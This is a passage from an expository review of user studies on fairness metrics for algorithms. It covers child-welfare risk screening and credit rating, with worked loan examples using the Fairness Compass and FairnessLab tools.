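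To protect families' privacy, Cheng and colleagues used synthetic data modelled on the county's. They reduced the score to "high risk" or "low risk" and left out many of the 100 or more attributes that screening uses, to keep the cases readable.

The interviews took place over video and lasted about 90 minutes each. A researcher introduced the study and the interface, and participants then shared their screens and thought aloud. They first saw 14 fixed pairs of cases, with the predictions hidden, and said for each pair whether the algorithm should prioritise one child or treat both alike. Next they looked at random pairs with the predictions visible and pointed out any unfair treatment. Finally, they ranked the features by importance and explored the scatterplot.

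Participants chose fairness rules in conversation with an interviewer, during the first of these stages. The interviewer used drawings to explain three rules to each participant. One drawing shows a breach of demographic parity, with 75% of infants but only 50% of adolescents labelled high-risk. For each rule, the interviewer asked whether a fair algorithm should follow it with respect to five features that the study treats as protected: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

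| Rule | What it requires | Answers in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The algorithm does not use the feature | 41.7% |
| Demographic parity | The algorithm labels the same share of each group high-risk | 43.3% |
| Equalized odds | The algorithm is equally accurate at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases in each group | 66.7% |

Only demographic parity and equalized odds are fairness metrics. Unawareness is a rule about inputs and belongs to procedural fairness. Participants could accept all three rules or none, so the percentages add up to more than 100. They never had to rank the rules, although demographic parity and equalized odds often conflict.

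### What people preferred and why

Eight of the 12 participants were social work students, five of them with experience as social workers, and the other four were parents. Cheng and colleagues recruited the parents through their own social media and parent groups, not through the child welfare system. Only one participant was Black, which is a serious gap in a study of a system whose critics worry most about Black families. The students and parents showed no difference in their patterns of answers, but with only four parents, only a very large difference would have been visible.

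Equalized odds had the most support, from eight people, mainly because they wanted the algorithm to be accurate for everyone. One student's goal was 100% accuracy, but if forced to choose, the student preferred equal accuracy across groups. Cheng and colleagues consider such views consistent with equalized odds, but these views are also consistent with a weaker requirement, equal overall accuracy. Suppose two groups each contain 100 children, 20 of them at high risk. In the first group, the algorithm misses 10 of those 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the other 80. In the second, it misses none and wrongly flags 20. The algorithm correctly classifies 80% of the children in each group, but it violates equalized odds because it misses half of the high-risk children in the first group and none in the second. A participant who took "equally accurate" to mean equal overall accuracy would have approved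 of it.

Supporters of equalized odds also disagreed about whether to lower accuracy to achieve it. One way to achieve it is to make the algorithm less accurate for the group it serves best. Most participants disliked this, and one student rejected equalized odds because of it. Another student endorsed equalized odds for all five features but did not want accuracy lowered, while one parent was willing to lower it. An engineer would therefore need to know more than whether someone supports equalized odds to implement it as they want.

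Participants were roughly evenly divided on demographic parity, even for race. Some saw similar rates as a good goal but not a requirement. Others expected real differences in risk, for example because very young children are more vulnerable. One student noted, unprompted, that fewer adults see children under five, so older children may be reported more often without suffering more abuse. Specialists also worry about this kind of bias in records. Other participants thought balancing the rates would be manipulation, or worried that the algorithm "would be focused on meeting a number". Earlier crowdsourced research on criminal risk and skin cancer had found demographic parity closest to people's idea of fairness. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the different setting and participants may explain the contrast.

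Support for unawareness depended on which feature the algorithm would ignore. Half of the participants wanted it to ignore race, gender and public assistance, but only two wanted it to ignore the child's age. Several pointed out that a child too young to talk cannot tell anyone about abuse. One parent feared that using race would leave room for "systemic racism" but still wanted race recorded so that somebody could report disparities. This distinction is sound, because auditors can use race to check for disparities even if the algorithm doesn't use it to make predictions.

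### The same answer for every feature

Participants mostly gave the same answer about a rule regardless of which feature the interviewer asked about. On average, 4.4 of a person's five answers agreed, and for equalized odds all five did. A person who tossed a coin for each answer would average 3.4, so the agreement is above chance, but by less than the 4.4 alone suggests.

Cheng and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of settled beliefs, and participants' explanations partly support this. One student explained why they rejected equalized odds across ages, then said the same reason held "regardless of the identity". Another had prioritised the younger of two children and later cited that choice when rejecting demographic parity across ages. But being asked the same question five times also encourages people to repeat their answers. So does having only three metrics to choose from, because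 someone who thinks race and age call for different treatment has few ways to express that. Luo and colleagues raise this doubt, and their own participants, who had more metrics to choose from, matched particular metrics to particular features.

Participants were more consistent in their own judgements than they were with one another. They were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs of cases, in which the allegation was more serious for one child. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people prioritised the younger child and five wanted equal treatment. Most wanted equal treatment when only race or gender differed. To train an algorithm on such judgements, developers would need a way to settle the disagreements, and Cheng and colleagues suggest voting or deliberation.

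### Objections that no metric covered

Some answers fit none of the three metrics. One student wanted higher accuracy for larger groups and for those suffering the most abuse, to help as many endangered children as possible. Another wanted the algorithm to be more accurate for children of colour, whom this student considered more at risk. Both wanted deliberate inequality in favour of particular children, which would be a fault under a metric that requires equal rates.

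Others wanted predictions to follow the evidence. One student thought high-risk labels should match data on who suffers abuse, even if that meant labeling some groups high-risk more often than others. Cheng and colleagues warn that matching the data could reinforce past injustice. Another participant, asked whether a gap in error rates was unfair, said it depended on the reason for the gap, which no formula can determine from the rates alone.

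Several people also called a prediction unfair because they thought it was wrong. One student objected to a low-risk label for a child whose only parent was accused of substance abuse. The student thought that the child needed help and, when the interviewer asked, said the objection did not come from a comparison with a similar case. Individual fairness metrics compare people, so they do not capture a complaint about a single mistake. Participants also lacked information that might have changed their judgement, such as why a family was receiving public assistance.

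One parent pointed out that screeners don't have to base a decision purely on the algorithm. Fair predictions can therefore lead to unfair decisions, and vice versa. An evaluation of decisions by Rittenhouse and co-authors, accepted for publication in 2026, found that introducing the Allegheny tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children in investigations and removals from home. Other objections concern the use of prediction itself. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a later project by several of the same researchers, asked affected people whether agencies should use such tools at all.

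### How far to trust the preferences

The percentages are hard to interpret because participants in the interviews understood the questions about demographic parity and equalized odds in three ways. Some thought they were being asked whether meeting the rule would be enough to make the algorithm fair, others whether the algorithm had to meet the rule to be fair, and others whether somebody should force it to meet the rule. People with the same opinion could therefore give opposite answers. For example, one student said "yes" to demographic parity and one parent said "no", although both liked the idea of similar rates and neither thought them essential.

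At least two of the four people who rejected equalized odds did so because they thought the question was about forcing the algorithm to comply. Cheng and colleagues accept that these two might have said "yes" to a different question, which would have raised support from eight people to ten. They recommend that researchers state which question they are asking in future studies.

Cheng and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood the rules, and there is a reasonable case for that decision. As Nakao and colleagues note, the interface was only meant to help draw out people's ideas of fairness. Cheng and colleagues wanted the reasons behind people's answers, which earlier methods had often failed to capture. An interviewer can ask what someone means, and the interviews revealed the three readings. Many of the reasons are also useful even if the participant could not define the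 metric. For example, a developer can still act on the remark about children under five.

The percentage of participants who supported equalized odds is of little use to a developer unless those participants knew what it requires. Saha and colleagues' participants also had explanations and pictures, and many still misunderstood the rules. The social work students had an interviewer at hand and may well have done better, but we can't know without a test of their understanding, which most studies of such tools also lack. An interviewer notices a misunderstanding only if the participant says something that reveals it. Facilitated sessions also can't show whether people could use the interface alone. Some participants found it hard even with help, particularly when two cases differed in many features, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure how demanding the task was.

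People might also answer differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial choices, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. They changed their answers more often on choices they found difficult and hardly ever on easy ones. The task closely resembles comparing two children's cases, so a single interview is an unreliable guide to people's views on the contested pairs. Whether opinions about metrics vary as much is unknown. The method of asking may also affect the answers. Hsiao, Roth and colleagues are investigating this in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, with a tool that lets people set risk cut-offs and see the resulting trade-offs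 between metrics.

Better explanations may help. Luo and colleagues credit Cheng and colleagues with showing the value of explaining metrics directly, but argue that simplified text and graphics may hinder understanding when users cannot examine the details. Their own tool lets users trace each of eight metrics back to individual cases.

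## Choosing among eight metrics in credit rating

Participants in the child welfare interviews could accept or reject three rules. In two later studies by researchers at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu, people without AI expertise chose among the eight metrics from the loan example and could look up the individual applicants behind each figure. In the first, *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people to rank the metrics individually and then agree on a choice in teams. In the second, *I think this is fair*, they asked people which features to examine, which metric suited each feature and how much inequality to tolerate.

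Both studies use the German Credit data, a set of records on 1,000 loan applicants from when Germany still used the Deutschmark. Each record contains a credit rating of good or bad and 20 features, such as savings, job and whether the applicant has a registered telephone. The researchers trained a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted features, to predict the rating. It was right for 76% of the 200 applicants whom participants could examine. A prediction of good credit counts as an approval.

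### The screens of the Fairness Explainer and Explorer

The first study's tool, the Fairness Explainer and Explorer (FEE), has a dashboard that opens with a table of applicants, one per row. The columns for the experts' credit rating, the model's prediction, and the model's confidence always stay in view. Users can sort and filter the rows, for example to see only women predicted to have bad credit.

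A second panel explains the model. It defines terms such as "protected feature", shows the model's accuracy in pie charts and lists the weight of every feature. A green bar means the feature pushes the prediction towards good credit, and a red bar means the opposite.

The metrics appear next, in three panels for groups, subgroups and individuals. The user picks age, gender or foreign-worker status, or combines them to form subgroups such as young women. Each metric appears as a dot on a scale. The user sets the fairness threshold with a slider that widens or narrows a green "fairness zone". Dots outside the zone turn red, so the user can see which metrics the model passes at that threshold.

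Each dot leads to a page with a written definition and three bars, one for each group and one for the difference between them. If the bars are unclear, users can press a button to see the people they represent. Each applicant is shown as an icon, with a green background for a good rating and a red one for a bad rating, and the icons sit in coloured blocks. The formula underneath uses these blocks instead of symbols. For predictive equality by age, it divides the number of under-25s with bad ratings whom the model approved by the number of all under-25s with bad ratings, does the same for older applicants, and subtracts one result from the other. Clicking an icon finds that person in the table.

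Each individual fairness metric has its own display. For counterfactual fairness, a pie chart shows the score for the chosen feature, and icons show the people whose prediction changes when the software flips that feature. For consistency, each applicant is a dot, and clicking a dot shows the applicant's five nearest neighbours and their predictions.

On the last screen, users can change an expert's rating or a prediction and see how the group metrics change. This can teach people how the metrics differ. Changing a prediction from refusal to approval changes the group's approval rate, and therefore demographic parity. Changing a rating from bad to good does not affect demographic parity, but it adds the applicant to the people whom equal opportunity compares. Eight of the 18 participants praised this feature.

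### What 18 people chose

The participants were aged 18 to 47, and all but one had a degree. None had a background in AI, although two worked in computing. Each spent an hour with a researcher, watching a video tutorial, exploring FEE while thinking aloud, and then ranking their three favourite metrics.

| Metric | First choice | Among top three |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 |
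| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 7 |
| Predictive equality | 0 | 3 |
| Outcome test | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 2 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people could not decide between counterfactual fairness and consistency. One of them also gave a second choice that depended on the data: equal opportunity if most applicants have good ratings, predictive equality if most have bad ones, and equalized odds if the numbers are equal. This second choice is counted here under all three metrics.

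Fifteen of the 18 participants ranked conditional statistical parity in their top three of the eight metrics, which is a good deal of agreement. Their first choices did vary, and Luo and colleagues stress this disagreement. Nobody put demographic parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric.

People who liked conditional statistical parity wanted to compare similar applicants. One participant with a management job cared most about how other managers fared and thought that mixing different jobs would be "another discrimination". FEE offered four legitimate features: job, savings, employment and credit history. One participant objected that dividing people by employment or credit history isn't fair because age affects both. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised the same problem about features correlated with race.

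Supporters of counterfactual fairness mostly said that age, gender and foreign-worker status should not affect loan decisions. Those who chose consistency wanted to know that people like them got the same decision, but five participants doubted that anyone could measure similarity objectively. Five participants rejected demographic parity because it ignores people's qualifications.

For 16 of the 18 participants, the first choice was a metric that doesn't use the expert ratings. Such metrics may be easier to follow because the user doesn't have to keep track of both a rating and a prediction. But nobody put demographic parity first, even though it doesn't use the ratings either and is the simplest metric of all, so ease alone can't explain the choices.

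#### How much unfairness they accepted

Participants also set one threshold for each kind of fairness. On average, they accepted a gap of up to 9.28 percentage points between groups and 13.00 points between subgroups, and required a score of at least 92.44% on the individual fairness metrics. Luo and colleagues call these thresholds stricter than the law and common practice. But the group average is only 0.72 points below the usual 10, with nine people setting a threshold below 10, five choosing exactly 10 and four going higher. The subgroup average is looser than 10 points. The thresholds for gaps can't be compared with the four-fifths rule, because they limit a difference and the rule limits a ratio.

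Seven people were more lenient with subgroups than with groups. Some explained that considering more features calls for more leeway. This makes mathematical sense because a group's approval rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the largest gap between subgroups is always at least as big as the gap between the groups. Suppose the model approves 80% of men of any age, 70% of young women and 90% of older women. If half of the women are young, the gap between men and women is zero, but the largest gap between subgroups is 20 points.

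Most participants accepted some unfairness because they thought perfection was impossible. Only one mentioned that a fairer model might be less accurate, and that person's thresholds were among the loosest (17 points, 32 points and 80%). One case proves little, but the others might have been less strict if FEE had shown them how much accuracy a strict threshold could sacrifice.

Eight participants found the tool cognitively challenging. One called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting", and another needed about half of the hour-long session to understand the tool. Ten participants found it engaging. Six wanted to know what the metrics meant in practice. One of these six could follow the calculations but not see their point, yet still ranked three metrics, as everyone else did.

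### How three teams reached agreement

EARN stands for explain, ask, review and negotiate. Participants completed the first two steps in solo sessions, then met in three teams for the other two. Luo and colleagues put people with similar preferences into different teams so that each team would have differences to settle. Each team had to select or define a metric that every member could approve. The researchers stayed out of the discussion and kept a voting method in reserve, but no team needed it.

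The first team began by majority vote. It chose subgroups over groups, dropped the least popular metrics, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. One member argued that group metrics can lead the system to refuse a man and approve a woman with the same income, just to even up the totals. Another replied that preferring individual fairness was selfish, because society also needs equality between groups. They settled on conditional statistical parity for the system as a whole, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complains.

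In the second team, members took turns presenting and justifying their choices with FEE, and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed grouping people by conditional statistical parity and applying an individual metric within the groups. All but one member wanted that metric to be counterfactual fairness. The remaining member wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

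Two people dominated the debate in the third team, which had five members because one was absent. The winning argument was that a lender should first remove the influence of age, gender and foreign-worker status and only then consider factors such as employment. The team therefore put counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

All three teams ended with a combination of metrics, and the rules of the exercise largely explain why. Everyone had to agree, teams could define a metric as well as select one, and adding a metric took no extra work because nobody had to build a model that satisfied the result. The second team, for example, reached agreement by including consistency for the sake of one member.

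Problems would appear when a lender tried to apply the combination. Suppose a model passes the flip test because it ignores gender, but approves fewer women than men in skilled jobs. The lender can close the gap by adding points to women's scores. Some women would then lose their approval if the software flipped their gender, so the model would fail the flip test. The teams have different priorities, so the first two might accept this change and the third might reject it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts may arise, but they don't report the thresholds needed to tell whether a model passes the combined metrics.

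The first team's complaints procedure has another weakness, which a member of a different team noticed while using FEE. The model gave age, gender and foreign-worker status weights close to zero, so flipping them changed very few predictions. A refused applicant who asked for this second check would almost always hear that the decision stood, even if features related to gender or age had counted against them.

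Adding up the individual rankings would have given a different result. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. But all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one adopted consistency. A member of the first team had argued against consistency because they would have to explain to people what a "neighbor" is. Discussion may lead teams to favour metrics that are easy to defend aloud, which is not necessarily a fault when the rule affects the public.

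### One metric for each feature

The EARN researchers had decided in advance which features to protect, but in the 2026 study, Luo and colleagues let participants decide. They recruited 30 people, aged 21 to 76 but mostly in their twenties, and met each in person for nearly two hours. Participants did not receive their own credit rating, because people tend to find a system fairer when it has just favoured them.

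The session had three tasks. Participants first ticked the features they considered crucial for assessing fairness and dragged them into order. To help, the tool showed how heavily the model relied on each feature and drew a causal graph, with arrows between features that influence one another. Participants then chose a metric and a threshold for each feature. Besides the eight metrics, the menu offered "custom fairness", which let participants describe a metric aloud or in writing while the researcher took notes. Finally, participants could reorder their list, since satisfying all their choices at once might be impossible.

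Four of the 30 participants thought a fair system was one that accurately judged who could afford a loan, and two of them added that everyone should go through the same process. One said that putting everyone to the same test would be "fairer than fair". Participants could not express this view with the tool, so Luo and colleagues analysed only the other 26, who wanted to prevent the system from discriminating.

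#### Features beyond the protected ones

The 26 participants chose six features each on average, and together they chose 19 of the 20. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular (21 people each), followed by age (20), telephone (15), dependents (12) and loan purpose (10). All but one person combined protected or sensitive features with others that the law does not protect, and eight did not put gender, age or foreign-worker status first. Ten changed their list at the end, mostly by moving a single feature.

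Participants worried about the unprotected features for different reasons. Several thought a lender should not judge whether one loan purpose was better than another. One said of the telephone feature, "I think that's just nonsense", meaning that having a number on file shows nothing about a person's credit.

This complaint concerns procedural fairness, because it is about what the model uses, but the tool offered only outcome metrics. The nearest equivalent is counterfactual fairness, in the form of the flip test, and six of the 15 people who selected the telephone chose it. They seem to have found a sensible way to say that the model shouldn't use the telephone. Luo and colleagues did set aside three participants' answers about features those participants explicitly wanted the model to ignore.

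#### Metrics and custom combinations

The 26 participants produced 128 feature-metric pairs. The table's middle column gives the number of pairs, and the last column comes from adding up the results Luo and colleagues list for each participant.

| Metric | Pairs | People who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 | 13 |
| Custom fairness | 28 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 | 6 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 | 10 |
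| Consistency | 18 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 10 | 5 |
| Predictive equality | 2 | 2 |
| Outcome test | 1 | 1 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |

Counting pairs can mislead because participants who picked many features are counted many times. Two participants account for 14 of the 20 choices of equal opportunity, and one accounts for eight of the 18 choices of consistency. Counterfactual fairness had broader support, as 20 of the 26 participants used it for at least one feature, either alone or in a custom combination.

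Luo and colleagues counted 20 people who used different metrics for different features and six who applied one metric or combination throughout. One participant chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom combination for loan purpose. In the child welfare interviews, which offered fewer options and repeated each question, people mostly gave the same answer for every feature.

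Participants chose seven different metrics for gender alone, but some pairings of feature and metric recurred. Five people chose equalized odds for foreign workers, often because they wanted fair treatment for both applicants with good credit and those with bad credit. Five chose counterfactual fairness for age, and three chose conditional statistical parity for dependents because they also wanted to take savings or salary into account. So few people chose each pairing that these are hints at best.

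Most of the custom metrics combined metrics from the menu, most often because each covered something the other missed. One participant wanted counterfactual fairness for dependents, so that having another child would not change the decision, and also equal opportunity for people who could afford the loan. Engineers could implement this by requiring both metrics, weighting them, or giving one precedence. They could also create a new metric by running the flip test only on applicants with good credit. The tool did not compute custom metrics, so participants set thresholds for them without seeing any results. Luo (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, later gave 18 people a tool for turning their own ideas of fairness into working criteria.

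#### Thresholds finer than the data

Thresholds in the second study were much stricter than in the first. They now measured the departure from a perfect score, so 0% was the strictest setting for every metric. The average was 6% for counterfactual fairness with age, 3.2% for equalized odds with foreign workers and 3.5% for conditional statistical parity with dependents, though the last figure comes from three people. But one man accepted 20% for all eight of his features, and another participant accepted 40% for three.

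Luo and colleagues reproduce an example screen that shows how such thresholds work on a small dataset. The screen compares the approval of men and women who have been in their jobs for a similar time.

| Time in job | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 points |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | under 1 point |
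| Under 1 year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 points |

A user with a threshold of 5 points would find the last row unfair to men. If the model had refused one more of the 20 women, the women's rate would have fallen to 75% and the gap to about 1 point, and the row would have passed. One decision in a group of 20 changes the group's rate by 5 points, so a threshold of 3.5 points is too fine for this data. The tool's published description gives no sign that it warned users about this.

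### Signs of misunderstanding

Luo and colleagues state that all 26 participants understood the tasks and completed them independently. They judged understanding from participants' spoken explanations of their choices and the researcher's follow-up questions, not from a test. Some of the remarks and choices they published give reason to doubt the claim.

Counterfactual fairness and consistency do not guarantee each other, although one participant thought that achieving one would bring about the other. For example, if a bank approved every man and refused every woman, and each applicant's five nearest neighbours were of the applicant's own sex, everyone would get the same decision as their neighbours, so consistency would be 100%. But flipping any applicant's gender would change the decision, so counterfactual fairness would be 0%.

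Two other participants used custom fairness to combine equal opportunity with the "true negative rate", the share of people with bad credit whom the model refuses. If they wanted this rate to be equal between groups, their combination was the same as equalized odds, which was already on the menu. Equal refusal rates imply equal approval rates, since a model that refuses 70% of people with bad credit approves the other 30%. They may instead have wanted the rate to be high, which is a demand for accuracy rather than fairness. Either way, five of the 28 custom pairs are poor evidence that the menu lacked a fairness metric these participants needed.

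The first study has similar cases. One participant chose predictive equality second because "bad people should not be provided with loans". But a lender who approves 90% of future defaulters in both groups satisfies predictive equality. Another participant liked the outcome test because it seemed to check which predictions were right. The test does compare predictions with ratings, but a model can pass even if only 40% of the people it approves have good credit, as long as the share is the same in both groups.

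Participants also understood some metrics correctly. The one who misread predictive equality correctly observed that demographic parity "doesn't actually care about real good or bad". Another explained accurately that equal opportunity leaves out everyone with a bad rating, and liked it for that reason. We can't tell how common mistakes were from a selection of quotations, but participants did make them even while thinking aloud in front of a researcher.

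Participants rated the second tool's usability at 61.83 out of 100 on average, below the benchmark of 68. Luo and colleagues attribute this partly to low marks on the questions about needing support, which they say were to be expected because a researcher was on hand to help with the software. That explanation is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the claim that everybody managed independently. Nine people said that understanding the metrics took a lot of time and effort.

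### Do different choices mean different values?

Luo and colleagues contrast these choices with the usual practice of AI experts and conclude that expert practice does not match what people consider fair. Their participants did choose differently, but it is harder to say whether this reflects different values, because no experts took part in either study.

The comparison relies on other publications' descriptions of what experts do at work. There, a data scientist has to satisfy lawyers, reuse the employer's existing code and deliver a model that still makes accurate predictions, while participants had none of these constraints. Experts with two free hours, the same tool and no obligation to build anything might also choose counterfactual fairness and a threshold of 3%. Luo and colleagues suggest involving both groups in future work, and giving both the same task would be the obvious way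 to find out.

The wording of the menu is another possible cause. In the second study, the explanation of conditional statistical parity is written in the user's voice, as a reason for choosing it: "this definition best aligns with my ideal definition of fairness". It then describes applicants with the same job, credit history and savings, which could easily suggest that the metric matches people on all three at once, but the tool matches them on one feature at a time. Someone who wanted to compare truly similar applicants would have got a looser match than the text seemed to describe. The explanation also presents grouping by such traits as an alternative to grouping by good or bad credit, and participants later gave much the same reason for their choice.

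The second study is also not an independent check on the first, because Luo and colleagues based the menu's descriptions of each metric's strengths and limitations partly on feedback from participants in the earlier research. If those participants' opinions of demographic parity influenced the descriptions, the fact that no one chose that metric in 2026 is less striking than it looks.

The thresholds are especially sensitive to wording. The researcher asked, "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" and explained that a higher number meant accepting more unfairness. Few people want to say they would accept a lot of unfairness. Asking how large a gap in approval rates should trigger an investigation might produce higher numbers, and it would be closer to the purpose of the four-fifths rule. The tool also showed no loss of accuracy or profit as the threshold tightened,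 so participants saw no downside to choosing a strict one.

The facilitator seems a less likely source of bias. In the second study, researchers explained only the procedure and the software and gave no opinions about fairness. But they also wrote down the custom metrics, and "true negative rate" is an unusual phrase for someone without AI training, so some of the precision in those definitions may come from the researchers.

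Even after these deductions, some evidence of different values remains. People rejected demographic parity for an accurate reason, which specialists such as Hardt and colleagues share. They described their worries about telephones and the purpose of loans in plain language, without relying on a menu of metrics. The four people whom Luo and colleagues left out of the analysis may be the best evidence, because they disagreed with the terms of the exercise instead of picking an option. The studies therefore support the general claim that people give more weight to relevance and individual circumstances than standard practice does. The evidence for any particular metric or threshold is much weaker.

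### The case for showing people the metrics

Luo and colleagues argue that showing people the logic of each metric is more robust than inferring a metric from their judgements of outcomes, because it lets them decide for themselves which one fits. Luo and colleagues add in the 2026 study that hiding the mathematics keeps people from taking part directly in the assessment and leaves others to interpret their wishes.

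The studies offer some support for this. Participants ruled out equal opportunity once they saw that it covered only people with good ratings. Others reconsidered their choices after editing labels and watching the metrics change. One member of the first team recognized a drawback of consistency only in discussion with the others. The misreadings described above surfaced only because people saw a named metric and explained why they liked it. An indirect method would have left the same confusion hidden in the data.

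But if people misunderstand the metric they choose, it misrepresents them just as badly as one a researcher guessed, and it looks more authoritative because they picked it. Showing the logic is sounder only for people who follow it, and neither study measured how many did. Luo and colleagues could have checked by using a method from the competing approach, showing each participant two sets of loan decisions, only one of which satisfied their chosen metric, and asking which was fairer. Anyone who preferred the other set would have reason to reconsider the metric.

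In 2025, Luo and colleagues thought the individual sessions could readily move online, where people would use FEE without a researcher present. A year later, they described independent use as challenging and underexplored. They now recommend that tools explain metrics with concrete examples, show less information at once and let users compare metrics side by side.

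## Answering moral questions that lead to a metric

In the credit studies, people chose metrics from a menu and sometimes misread them. With two other tools, users answer questions about the situation and their values, and their answers determine the metric. The Fairness Compass is a decision tree that leads to an existing metric, while FairnessLab assembles a metric from the answers.

### One loan case in the Fairness Compass

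Ruf and Detyniecki, researchers at the insurer AXA, published the Fairness Compass in 2021 as an interactive diagram. The user answers one question at a time and follows the matching branches to a group fairness metric. Notes beside each question give explanations and examples.

The lender in the earlier loan example approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 40 would.

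| Question | The lender's answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy of boosting a disadvantaged group? | No | Equal representation is not required |
| Are the base rates equal? | No, and the metric should reflect the difference | Demographic parity drops out |
| Is there a "ground truth", a reliable record of the right answers? | Yes, repayment records | Metrics that use true outcomes remain |
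| Does fairness depend more on precision or recall? | Recall | The outcome test drops out |
| Should the system produce a score or a decision? | A decision | Metrics for scores drop out |
| Which errors matter most? | False positives, meaning loans to people who will default | Predictive equality |

In lending, precision is the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall is the share of applicants able to repay who are approved. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest focusing on precision when a positive prediction leads to punishment, as in a fraud investigation, and on recall when it helps people, as in lending. The answer about ground truth is less reliable than it seems, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

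The lender passes, since it approves 30% of future defaulters in each group. A different answer to the second question can change the result. A lender who blames the gap in repayment on past discrimination can answer that the base rates should be equal. The next question is whether an "explaining variable", such as time in a job, justifies different approval rates. If not, the branch ends at demographic parity, and the lender has a ten-point gap in approval rates. If so, it ends at conditional statistical parity, which the same decisions satisfy exactly.

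Two more questions come up only on some branches. A user whose policy is to boost a group must choose between equal numbers and equal proportions. If ten women and two men apply for a job, inviting two of each gives equal numbers, and inviting five women and one man gives equal proportions. A user whose records consist of human judgements must consider whether those judgements were biased.

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) applies the tree to a bank twice. The first time, the bank wants to give disadvantaged groups better access to credit, so it answers yes to the policy question, chooses equal proportions and arrives at demographic parity. Buijsman cites research showing that this metric can harm the group it is meant to help, by leading banks to offer people loans they can't afford. The lender above would face this problem. To match group A, it must approve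 10 more people in group B, but only 8 of the 50 it now refuses would repay. At least 2 of the 10 would therefore default, and about 8 would default if the lender picked them at random.

The second time, the bank reports no such policy, gives most weight to false positives and arrives at predictive equality. Buijsman argues that the bank also meant well the first time and could not tell from the tree that its answers would do harm. Predictive equality does not rule out harm either. The lender already satisfies it, yet makes bad loans to 18 people in group B and 12 in group A.

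Users of the tree still need to know what base rates, precision and false positives are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *FairCompass*, built the tree into software that charts the user's own data, and demonstrated it with an invented expert who audits a model for setting loan sizes. The expert answers the question about base rates by noting that two-thirds of the records belong to men. But the base rate here is the share of each group with a high income, not each group's share of the records. Lay users will probably make mistakes on this question too, since the tool's designers did.

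The tree also covers only group fairness. No branch leads to counterfactual fairness, a popular choice in both credit studies.

Its clearest strength is that users can highlight their path and attach a reason to each answer. In *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) propose publishing this record for the people affected. Their example is a rapid Covid-19 test that should be fair to people under and over 60. The developers answer that a ground truth exists, because a slower PCR test can confirm the results. A member of the public could dispute that reason without knowing any formulas, although the developers would still choose the metric.

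### Building a metric in FairnessLab

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, presented a web application in which the user uploads past decisions and answers six questions. Four of them define fairness:

- How much does each outcome benefit or harm the people it affects?
- Which groups should be compared?
- Which members of those groups have an equal claim to the benefit?
- Which pattern of justice applies: equality, the best result for the worst-off group, extra weight for that group, or a minimum for every group?

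The other two questions are how to measure the decision-maker's own gain, and how much of it to give up for fairness.

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, suggest values for a loan example. A loan that the borrower repays is worth +10 to the borrower, and a default is worth −5. A refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. With these values, the average benefit from the lender's decisions is:

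Group A: (48 × 10 − 12 × 5 − 12 × 1) / 100 = 4.08

Group B: (32 × 10 − 18 × 5 − 8 × 1) / 100 = 2.22

If all applicants have an equal claim and justice means equality, the decisions are unfair to group B by 1.86 points. Now change one answer, so that only applicants who would repay have a claim:

Group A: (48 × 10 − 12 × 1) / 60 = 7.8

Group B: (32 × 10 − 8 × 1) / 40 = 7.8

The unfairness disappears under this second metric. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, prove that the metric is another form of equal opportunity. Whenever equal opportunity holds, the groups come out equal, whatever the exact values, provided they are the same for both groups. The result no longer depends on whether users value a default at −5 or −20.

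Baumann and colleagues derive other standard metrics in the same way. Demographic parity follows if a loan is equally good for everyone, including people who will default, and everyone has an equal claim to one. The outcome test follows if only approved applicants have a claim.

The pattern of justice matters most when the user compares policies. Suppose all applicants count again, and the lender refuses 17 more people in group A who would have repaid. Each of them drops from +10 to −1, so group A's average falls to 2.21 and the gap nearly vanishes. This is a great improvement by the standard of equality, although it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. If the user judges policies by the worst-off group instead, the change makes things slightly worse, because the lowest average falls from 2.22 to 2.21.

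FairnessLab's users could also detect the harm that Buijsman describes. If the lender approves ten more people in group B and eight of them default, both groups then have 60 approvals, but group B's average benefit falls from 2.22 to 2.04.

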